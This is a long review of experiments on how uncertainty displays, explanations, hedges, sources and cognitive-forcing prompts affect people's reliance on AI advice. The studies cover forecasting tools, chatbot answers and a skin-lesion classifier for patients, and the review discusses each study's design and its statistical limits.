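A user who rates every positive statement 4 and every negative statement 2 produces a score of 75. The score is not a percentage of tasks completed or questions answered correctly. No statement on the scale covers whether the user understood what the tool displayed or made a better decision with it, so someone who finds the tool easy to use but misreads its chart can still give it the highest score.

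FINCH scored 82 for usability in a study with five machine-learning experts, which Kleinau and colleagues describe as excellent, but one of the five at first misread its uncertainty display. The band around the curve shows how much the predictions for different records vary, and this expert took it for the model's uncertainty about a prediction. Predictions can vary widely even when the model's uncertainty about each one is low. For example, a model might confidently predict 500 bike rentals at 8 a.m. on workdays and 100 at weekends. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the average is 300 and the band extends 200 either way. Filtering the data to weekends would shrink the band to nothing without changing the model's uncertainty.

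All five experts also struggled with the view that separates a feature's own effect from its interactions with other features, and only three eventually felt they understood it. They disagreed on whether the explanations conveyed how accurate or reliable the model was. They liked being able to compare predictions with true outcomes, which may well help people find where a model performs poorly. But the study did not compare the experts' judgments with those of people without the tool, so the score of 82 is evidence that FINCH is pleasant to use but not that it improves trust calibration.

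### How to test the winter-weather tool

The draggable temperature profile needs the same kind of evidence. Becker and colleagues expect it to increase forecasters' trust and help them find situations where the model fails, but they leave systematic feedback from forecasters for future work. Even positive feedback would not be enough to show that the profile helps forecasters judge the model, since the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment also found interaction useful.

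A better test would give some forecasters the draggable profile and others a fixed display, then ask both groups where the model will be unsure in new storms and when they would issue a warning. The fixed display should show the probabilities of all four precipitation types. When the model predicted ice pellets but people on the ground reported freezing rain, freezing rain had the second-highest probability 77% of the time, with a typical probability of 28%. Forecasters could see that risk without dragging anything, so showing the comparison group only the most likely type would make the interactive tool look better than it is.

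The test should also check whether seeing the epistemic uncertainty helps forecasters. Becker and colleagues found that it was high for profiles where freezing rain and ice pellets are hard to tell apart, but that in individual cases of this kind it added no useful information beyond the probabilities.

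## Why do people follow a model that has signalled doubt, and what reduces it?

A warning that a model is unsure does not reliably stop people from accepting its wrong answers. In an experiment on low-carbohydrate meals (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021, *To Trust or to Think*), some participants saw the AI's explanations, and others saw the same explanations plus a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The second group did not do significantly better.

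Following a model that has signalled doubt can still be sensible if the user would be even less likely to be right alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this strategy-graded reliance, which judges a decision by what the person could expect at the time, not by how it turned out. But people also accept errors they could have caught. Researchers have proposed four explanations for this, and more than one may be true.

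| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is right | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes too much effort | Over-reliance falls when checking gets easier or accuracy pays more | Explanations that are quick to check |
| Any explanation looks like a sign of competence | Even an explanation that nobody reads increases over-reliance | Making people think before they see the advice |
| People misjudge their own ability | Underconfident people accept too much advice and overconfident people too little | Feedback on their own accuracy |
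| The explanation gives no way to verify the answer | Studying it longer does not help | A different kind of explanation |

### When is checking worth the effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, often without realising it.

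Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents to someone, and a check would catch and correct any error. If the model has a 95% chance of being right, checking gains her 2.5 cents on average. If it has a 60% chance, checking gains her 20 cents. If checking feels like 10 cents' worth of work, she will check the 60% answer and accept the 95% one. If it feels like 30 cents' worth, she will accept both. An uncertainty display makes checking more valuable but no easier, so on a hard task she may notice the warning and follow the model anyway.

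Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Highlighting the route reduced it in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), but not clearly in smaller ones |
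| Format of the route | It was lower with a highlighted route than with written directions ("left, left, up...") |
| Colour of the route | It fell to zero among 15 people whose route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus for each correct maze | It was lower with 50 cents than with one cent |

In the fifth experiment, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions. 100 credits were worth only ten cents, but the choices fit the idea that people value an explanation by how much work it saves them.

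An exploratory analysis found no difference in over-reliance between people given the written directions and people given no explanation. This is also evidence against the idea that any explanation looks like a sign of competence. However, the researchers had tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example by never stating the AI's accuracy, and a polished heatmap in a hospital may be more impressive. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality.

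### Higher stakes can backfire

Higher stakes increased over-reliance in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), whereas the 50-cent bonus had reduced it, as we would expect if effort were the main obstacle. In Johnson's experiment, 52 people diagnosed a fictional bone disease from X-rays of computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was correct on 28 of the 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild and expected a £1.50 bonus, which they would start to lose if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other group read that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50, which they would start to lose below 90%.

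The high-stakes group spent longer on each case with the AI but was no more accurate and over-relied more. In the low-stakes group, each extra standard deviation of decision time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. With high stakes, this advantage disappeared (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Johnson concludes that people under pressure deferred more the longer they deliberated, but these estimates show only that extra time no longer helped.

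The experiment was small, and both groups typically gave the diagnosis the highest importance rating, so the stakes may not have felt very different. A target of 90% may also have seemed out of reach with an AI that was right 70% of the time. But the conflict could also come from a difference between the tasks, because people who work longer on a maze can find out for certain whether an exit is the right one. Looking longer at an ambiguous X-ray may just make them less sure of their own judgment, which is roughly Johnson's explanation for the X-ray result.

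### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. They classified 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this and whether people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. These teams outperformed both in all five comparisons where the explanation let people check the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the teams also outperformed both when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores.

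This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified explanations as checkable or uncheckable after the results were known. For example, their entry for the earlier experiment on the fat content of meals mentions only the ingredient lists, not the photographs of similar meals, which helped people catch errors, though not enough to outperform the AI.

Highlighting part of a text makes an AI's answer easy to check in some tasks but not in others. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But if the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a line praising the special effects, the reader has to read the whole review to check the answer, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

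Most heatmaps give a doctor little help in checking a diagnosis, because colours on the lesion can look just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong. If the colours fall on a ruler in the photo instead, the diagnosis may still be right, so the doctor has to examine the lesion from scratch.

If the AI instead had to say which of three maze exits was closest, Fok and Weld predict that showing the route to one exit would not help people check the answer, but showing the shortest route to each would. The leaf explanations described earlier worked in a similar way, because people could compare the recommended species with the alternatives. Some answers cannot be verified whatever the software shows, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which depends partly on future events.

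### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing, which Raees and Papangelis list among the helpful interventions, interrupts people before they can accept advice automatically. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

In the experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two simple designs showed its advice and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the confidence warning. There were three forcing designs. One asked people to answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed the advice only if they clicked a button.

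| Result | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Complexity rating (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It did not improve accuracy across all meals either. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%, as people made less use of good advice.

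The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results give no reason to prefer the slowest. A 30-second wait per lesion would add 20 minutes to the day of a doctor who examines 40 lesions. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose by user ratings would probably drop those designs.

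Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. With the simple designs, high scorers accepted the wrong ingredient 77% of the time and low scorers 50%. The low scorers were no better at finding the right ingredient, because they made more mistakes of their own. Their lower acceptance rate therefore need not contradict the idea that people over-rely to avoid thinking.

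Forcing reduced over-reliance to 57% among high scorers and 37% among low scorers, but only the drop among high scorers was statistically significant. High scorers also became better at the full task of finding and replacing the ingredient, while low scorers did not improve significantly. The researchers worry that forcing mainly benefits people who already do well. Their evidence is limited because they analysed each group separately and did not test whether the effects differed between the groups.

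Other experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether this trait matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that it changed the effect of explanations in the hardest mazes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) found no difference in accuracy or mental load between high and low scorers among 288 people judging loan applications. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's biasing influence, particularly among low scorers.

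### Knowing how good your own judgment is

Asking people to answer first helps them compare their answer with the model's, but they also need to know how likely their own is to be right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 70% sure of its diagnosis of a lesion. A doctor who is right about 60% of such lesions but feels 80% sure will keep her own answer. Another who is right about 80% but feels only 60% sure will switch to the model's. Each loses ten percentage points of accuracy by misjudging herself. Only the second relies on the model too much, so underconfidence rather than overconfidence can explain why people follow doubtful advice.

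*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which people predicted incomes. In the first, 94 people gave an answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's advice. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well tended to over-rely on the AI more (a correlation of 0.34) and also to under-rely on it more (0.40).

The second experiment tested three ways to calibrate people's self-confidence, with 241 people and no AI. One group had to say why their answer might be wrong. Another could bet coins on each answer. A third first judged 20 extra cases, learned after each whether they had been right, and saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. All three groups were more accurate than people who got no help, but betting did not significantly improve calibration. Arguing against one's own answer did, but it was more mentally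 demanding than any other condition. Feedback also improved calibration and did not annoy people, but it took longer and required cases with known answers. The self-confidence of people who got no help was less appropriate than that of the feedback group, although they thought it was more appropriate than the feedback group thought theirs was.

In the third experiment, 117 people worked with an AI that displayed its confidence, and about half of them had the feedback session first. When people in this half disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. They under-relied on the AI less than the other group did, but they did not over-rely on it significantly less. They also made more errors when the AI's confidence was misleading, because they took it more seriously.

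The feedback session also gave people practice at the task, so it is hard to tell how much the change in self-confidence contributed. People who had the session were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, which was more often than the other group and slightly more often than the AI (75%). Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer after correct advice as under-reliance, so better first answers would lower it by themselves. When people initially disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback were not significantly more accurate. The session clearly made people better at the task, but there is less evidence that it made them better at using advice.

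### Choosing the prompt and the moment

The content of a prompt matters as well as its timing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Some had to look for hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Adding the question about changing a step brought no further benefit and may have done harm, yet users thought that question was more helpful.

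Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six aids for choosing meals with diabetes. Their 108 participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with one of the aids. Before any aid appeared, they abandoned 46% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and corrected 42% of their wrong answers when it was right, so bad advice changed their minds about as often as good advice. Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence, but not in the groups that answered questions from the AI or entered their own feedback. With only 18 people in each group, this is weak evidence that one aid is better than another.

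Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, chosen partly by the AI's uncertainty. People may already think harder about uncertain cases, since Cau and Spano's participants reported a higher mental load and followed the AI less when its confidence was low. If only one lesion in ten triggered the 30-second wait, the doctor with 40 patients would lose two minutes a day instead of 20. Fewer interruptions might also prevent alert fatigue, a problem among physicians that *Who Does What?* mentions in discussing how forcing can backfire. But a prompt that appears only when the model's confidence is low will never appear for its confident errors, and a doctor who gets used to the prompts may take their absence as a sign that the diagnosis is safe.

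## Do uncertainty displays work for chatbot answers?

Most attempts to show people how unsure a chatbot is have changed their behaviour without making their decisions more accurate. Plain-language hedges and links to sources have worked best so far. Highlighting the words a chatbot is unsure about has helped little, and in one experiment it made people agree with the chatbot more, even when it was wrong.

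### Why a sentence is harder than a label

A lesion classifier gives one label, so one number can describe its uncertainty. A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims, some much more reliable than others. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) used eight biographies of little-known people, which ChatGPT had written for an earlier dataset. They averaged 154 words and 34 separate claims, about 15 of them wrong.

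A single score for an answer with many claims is ambiguous, because it could correctly report either the chance that each claim is right or the chance that all of them are. If each of 34 claims has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 34 are right is only about 50%.

Chatbots run on large language models, which write text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next piece a probability. These probabilities measure how likely a word is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. Take this sentence, with made-up probabilities: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911."

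| Word | Probability | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| born | 25% | No, but the sentence could have continued in many other ways |
| Warsaw | 98% | No |
| Physics | 55% | Not by itself, and "Chemistry" would also have been true |
| 1911 | 70% | Yes, because her physics prize came in 1903 |

Software that highlights improbable words would colour "born" most strongly, although it is correct, and would colour "1911" more faintly than "Physics". The error also can't be assigned to a single word. Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911, so changing either "Physics" or "1911" would make the sentence true.

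### Estimating a language model's uncertainty

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) sort methods for estimating uncertainty into three groups: word probabilities, self-reported confidence, and agreement between repeated answers.

Word probabilities take almost no extra computation because the model already produces them, but they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. Self-reported confidence can cover a claim, a reasoning step or a whole answer, but it is often too high, as it was with the patients' skin photographs described earlier.

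The software measures agreement by sending the model the same question several times. If seven answers out of ten date Curie's physics prize to 1911 and three date it to 1903, agreement on 1911 is 70%. Phrasing no longer affects the figure, provided the software can recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing. But ten answers take ten times as much computation as one, and a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time.

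None of these methods checks a claim against outside sources, but Do and Geyer mention another approach that compares each claim with retrieved documents. It can catch a mistake that the model makes confidently, but only if the search finds a reliable document.

### By word, by step or by answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how much detail a display should give. Their 192 participants were Americans who had used language models but did not work in medicine. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, along with links to sources and a search box. The AI answered four of the eight correctly.

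The four groups had 48 people each. One saw no uncertainty. For the per-answer group, a bar and a percentage showed the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. The per-step group saw a diagram that connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own self-reported estimate. For the per-word group, the software shaded words in red according to this formula:

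uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's pieces)

Averaging can hide a low-probability piece of a word. If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 10%, the formula gives an uncertainty of 57%, although the model had only an 8% chance of producing the whole word.

| Result | No display | Per word | Per step | Per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
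| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Right final answers | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Word highlighting made people agree more with the chatbot's answers, but by about the same amount whether the answers were right or wrong, so it did not make them better at spotting errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassures people about particular parts of an answer, perhaps because the unshaded words look safe. Some users treated the shading as a guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise". The rise in agreement was statistically significant, but the study compared three displays with the baseline on about ten measures, so one or two such differences could arise by chance.

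The per-step diagram made people less likely to check the sources. Compared with the group that saw no display, their odds of clicking a link were 58% lower, and they also searched the web less. Someone who would otherwise click half the time would click about 30% of the time. The paper gives different percentages for link clicks in different passages, so the odds ratio is the better figure to use. People who saw the diagram checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while the group with no display did not. They may have been better at choosing what to check but lost the benefit by checking less.

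A percentage can be hard to interpret, as the per-answer score shows. One question asked whether the drug dupilumab received American approval for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis, a disease of the nose and sinuses. The AI answered "no", with an uncertainty of 87%. If that meant an 87% chance of being wrong, "yes" was by far the better answer, and it was correct. Another wrong answer had an uncertainty of 75%. People shown these scores still agreed with more than half of the wrong answers. Some participants complained that they did not know where the scores came from.

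None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The questions were hard even for people who checked the answers, and one participant who reported verifying them carefully got only half right.

The experiment also can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in behaviour, because the estimation method and the picture changed along with it. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since each level needs its own method and picture. Still, people might have checked less because they saw uncertainty for each step or because the diagram summarised the answer neatly, which one person gave as a reason for not checking.

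### What models know and what readers believe

A chatbot's answer can sound equally confident whether the model is nearly certain or close to guessing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how this affects readers, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. In an account by his university, UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and readers' ability to do so.

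If a model's internal confidence averages 60% but its readers are 80% sure on average, the calibration gap is 20 points. If, across many pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model is more confident in the right one 75% of the time and readers are only 60% of the time, the discrimination gap is 15 points. A warning that made readers 20 points less sure of every answer would close the calibration gap but leave the discrimination gap unchanged.

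People overestimated how accurate the answers were when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps.

This is good evidence that ordinary wording can convey uncertainty. Doing so is easier for a question with one short answer than for a biography with 34 facts, where a single hedge at the start can't show which facts to doubt. The wording also has to reflect the model's internal confidence, and that confidence has to be informative.

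### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedges can change people's decisions even when they are unrelated to whether an answer is right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of those answers were right. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another group saw general hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

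First-person hedges cut users' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI, who mostly searched the web, were right 74.2% of the time.

| Right final answers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
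| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People who saw first-person hedges also caught more of the errors in answers without a hedge, which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the whole system. General hedges had no such effect. Participants' comments fit this pattern. About 21% of the people who saw first-person hedges attributed them to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. The general-hedge group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting information. The comparison is exploratory, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

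Because the hedges were random, they could help only by making people more careful with an unreliable AI. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. If those effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower accuracy by about two points. With a reliable chatbot, hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

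Hedges also led people to search the web themselves. People in the first-person group reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that such cues motivate people to verify answers. They found positive effects on user experience in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. But Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, which would give a company that measures success by repeat visits a reason to remove them.

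### Sources and contradictions

People can check a chatbot's answer against linked sources, but a fluent explanation can make checking seem unnecessary. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both features with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight factual questions with the help of Theta, a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, which need not describe how the model reached it.

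The last column of the table shows people's estimated accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time and people responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| Answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, Theta right 50% of the time | Overall, Theta right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
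| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, people did best with sources alone. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, adding an explanation would help overall because people would reject fewer right answers, but they would still score much lower than the 90% they could get by always agreeing with it. The study exaggerates this gap because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

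Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. The links in the experiment were real and tended to be accurate, but a real chatbot's links can be broken or fail to support the answer, so trusting an answer because it has links is risky.

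Contradictions within an answer also helped people catch errors. Theta wrongly claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the particular questions could explain some of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. Readers could check a highlighted contradiction themselves, unlike a word marked red for its low probability.

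### Highlighting doubtful facts or hiding them

A chatbot could highlight the facts that are likely to be false instead of colouring improbable words. Do and Geyer tested this with 148 employees of their own company, IBM. Participants read four of the ChatGPT biographies and judged whether a statement about each person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check. Human annotators had already labelled every fact as right or wrong, so the display worked like a nearly perfect error detector.

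| Treatment of the false facts | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Highlighted in orange | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Unmarked, with true facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People who saw the false facts in orange judged fewer statements correctly than people who saw them removed or made vague. They also did worse than people who saw no marks, though Do and Geyer do not report that difference as significant. They opened Wikipedia less often too. That difference was also not significant, but it resembles the result for the per-step diagram, which people seem to have used in place of outside evidence.

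Software made false facts vague by replacing, for example, "moving to Paris in 1950" with "moving to another country in the 1950s". Vagueness and removal both raised trust, and the answers deserved more trust because they contained fewer errors. But the test favoured these designs. When a false statement was missing from the biography, participants could take its absence as a hint that it was wrong. A real error detector would also remove some true facts and miss some false ones, and readers couldn't tell which.

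Other studies of highlighting have mixed findings on whether people like it. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred and trusted answers in which every phrase was coloured by its factuality score, and found them easier to validate than plain text. Do and colleagues also describe workshops run by Leiser and colleagues, where participants had asked for similar displays, such as percentages or high, medium and low ratings with coloured underlines. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found that highlighting uncertainty worsened people's opinions and affected reliance less than the two other interventions tested. One of those, a disclaimer about relying on the model, improved appropriate reliance, but only on questions from the American law school admission test.

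Do and Geyer cite an experiment by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues on AI-written code, in which some users wondered why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. That objection is reasonable if the software has detected a definite error. Highlighting makes more sense when the code is only possibly wrong and the user can check it.

In the title of their paper, *More is not better*, Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about visual cues and call trust calibration fragile. According to Benk and Sokol, the work covers personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. Personal decisions, such as whether to change jobs, often have no clear right answer. Benk and Sokol add that an AI can change a user's goals in the process.

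### What chatbots show now

Villavicencio and colleagues note that the major chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Many also link to sources, and some hedge in words. The warning is the same on every answer, so it may reduce trust overall but can't help anyone decide which answer to doubt. Many users no longer need the warning. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who had no uncertainty display often checked the answers because they already knew that chatbots make things up.

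Across the experiments, people could become more or less accepting of a chatbot without getting better at spotting its errors, and adding detail to a display did not solve this. Sources and visible contradictions worked better because they gave people evidence about the answer itself. This suggests that placing links next to the claims they support would help more than adding shades of red, although the experiments have not compared the two directly.

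Some users can't see colours or bars. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports that AI systems used by blind people often answer without signalling uncertainty. A blind person who uses one to tell apart two almost identical medicine boxes may be relying on a guess. The warning has to be in the words of the answer, along with a suggested next step, such as turning the box or asking a pharmacist.

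## How should explanation tools be designed for people without technical training?

Designers have few tested rules for showing a model's uncertainty to people without technical training. Plain warnings and practice with feedback have helped in some experiments, while general introductions to a model and its accuracy have done little. It is safest to test every display with the people who will use it, because even experienced professionals misread common ones.

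### Patients and professionals face different decisions

People without technical training include members of the public and professionals who know their own field but not machine learning. The two groups need different things from a display because they make different decisions and can check different things for themselves.

| User | Decision | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a photograph of a mole | See a doctor, take another photograph or wait | Whether the photograph is sharp and the mole has changed |
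| Doctor | Whether to order a biopsy | The lesion and the patient's history |
| Ward manager | How many nurses to put on a shift | Whether the forecast fits the ward's usual pattern |
| Delivery driver | Which hours to work | The day's earnings, once it is over |

A display for patients has to include the next step along with the confidence score. A doctor who sees a low score can examine the lesion again or order another test, but a patient who sees "55%" has no diagnosis of her own to compare it with and no professional procedure to follow.

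### Five introductions to a skin-lesion classifier

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested whether a better introduction helps the public judge an AI system. Their 418 UK participants were representative by sex, age and region, although 66% had a degree.

Each participant judged 15 predictions about skin lesions, each shown with three cues. The first was the model's prediction, a melanoma score from 0 to 100. The second was a reliability score, also from 0 to 100, which measured how closely the photograph matched the training data in the network's internal representation. The third was a heatmap, shown with an expert's outline of the lesion.

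Before the task, everyone learned the usual warning signs of melanoma and how to read the display. The researchers then varied the rest of the introduction.

| Introduction | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two predictions about which the model was confident |
| Negative examples | Two predictions about which it was unsure |
| Full disclosure | One of each |
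| Limitations | One of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction |

For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% who estimated accuracy best earned a £1.50 bonus. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and six indicators of the model's quality, such as the share of the 15 predictions that person saw that were correct.

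Showing people positive rather than negative examples made no detectable difference. Only the limitations introduction affected calibration, mainly compared with the low-information group, and only on the case-by-case ratings. The effect did not appear in a general trust questionnaire once the researchers had accounted for earlier differences between people, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

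This is weak support for disclosing limitations. The differences appeared with only three or four of the six indicators, and Ventura and colleagues call them inconsistent. People who had seen the demonstration also trusted the predictions more than the low-information group did (73 against 67 out of 100), which is surprising because the demonstration showed that blurring a photograph can change the answer. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the full-disclosure group, whose introduction lacked only the demonstration. The examples and the demonstration may have worked together, or people may have trusted the system more because they had read more about it.

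The cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the introductions. Each participant received one of five sets of 15 cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration and 33% of the variation in accuracy estimates, while the introductions explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were.

Part of this gap could come from the arithmetic, though. Suppose the model is right on nine of the 15 cases in one set (60%) and 11 of the 15 in another (73%). Someone who rates every prediction at 70 will be ten points off with the first set and three points off with the second, even if they noticed no difference between the sets. When the researchers analysed the ratings themselves instead of their distance from an indicator, the sets explained only 6% to 7% of the variation and the introductions about 5%.

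The researchers found no evidence that participants' judgments became better calibrated with practice, but their statistical models of calibration over time did not give usable results. Participants also never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The experiment is therefore not evidence against practice with feedback.

Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so a designer who asks the public about all three will get roughly the same answer to each. The researchers compared average ratings with average performance, so a person could score well while trusting right and wrong predictions equally.

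### What to do when the cues conflict

In one of the study's cases, the model strongly predicted melanoma, with a score of 98. Its heatmap overlapped with 90% of the expert's outline, so it had used the right part of the picture. But the reliability score was only 11, which meant the photograph was unlike those the model had learned from.

The low reliability score means that the 98 is poor evidence either way, not that a melanoma is less likely. The patient still has no reason to think the mole is harmless and should have it examined. The same reasoning applies to other conflicts.

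| Melanoma score | Reliability | Heatmap | Meaning | Next step for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 11 | On the lesion | A strong prediction about an unfamiliar picture | See a doctor |
| 3 | 11 | On the lesion | A reassuring prediction with little behind it | Ignore the reassurance and take a better photograph or see a doctor |
| 3 | 90 | On a ruler beside the lesion | The ruler may have caused the prediction | Take the photograph again without the ruler |
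| 50 | 90 | On the lesion | A familiar but ambiguous lesion | See a doctor, since another photograph is unlikely to help |

In each row, a warning cue can override a reassuring result but not an alarming one, because a missed melanoma does much more harm than an unnecessary appointment. A clinic with too few appointments might need a different rule. No experiment has tested whether patients would follow these rules or benefit from them.

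All three cues can look reassuring when the prediction is wrong, so a patient whose mole is growing should see a doctor whatever the display shows. At home she would also have no expert's outline to compare with the heatmap. The app should probably combine the cues itself and show her only the next step.

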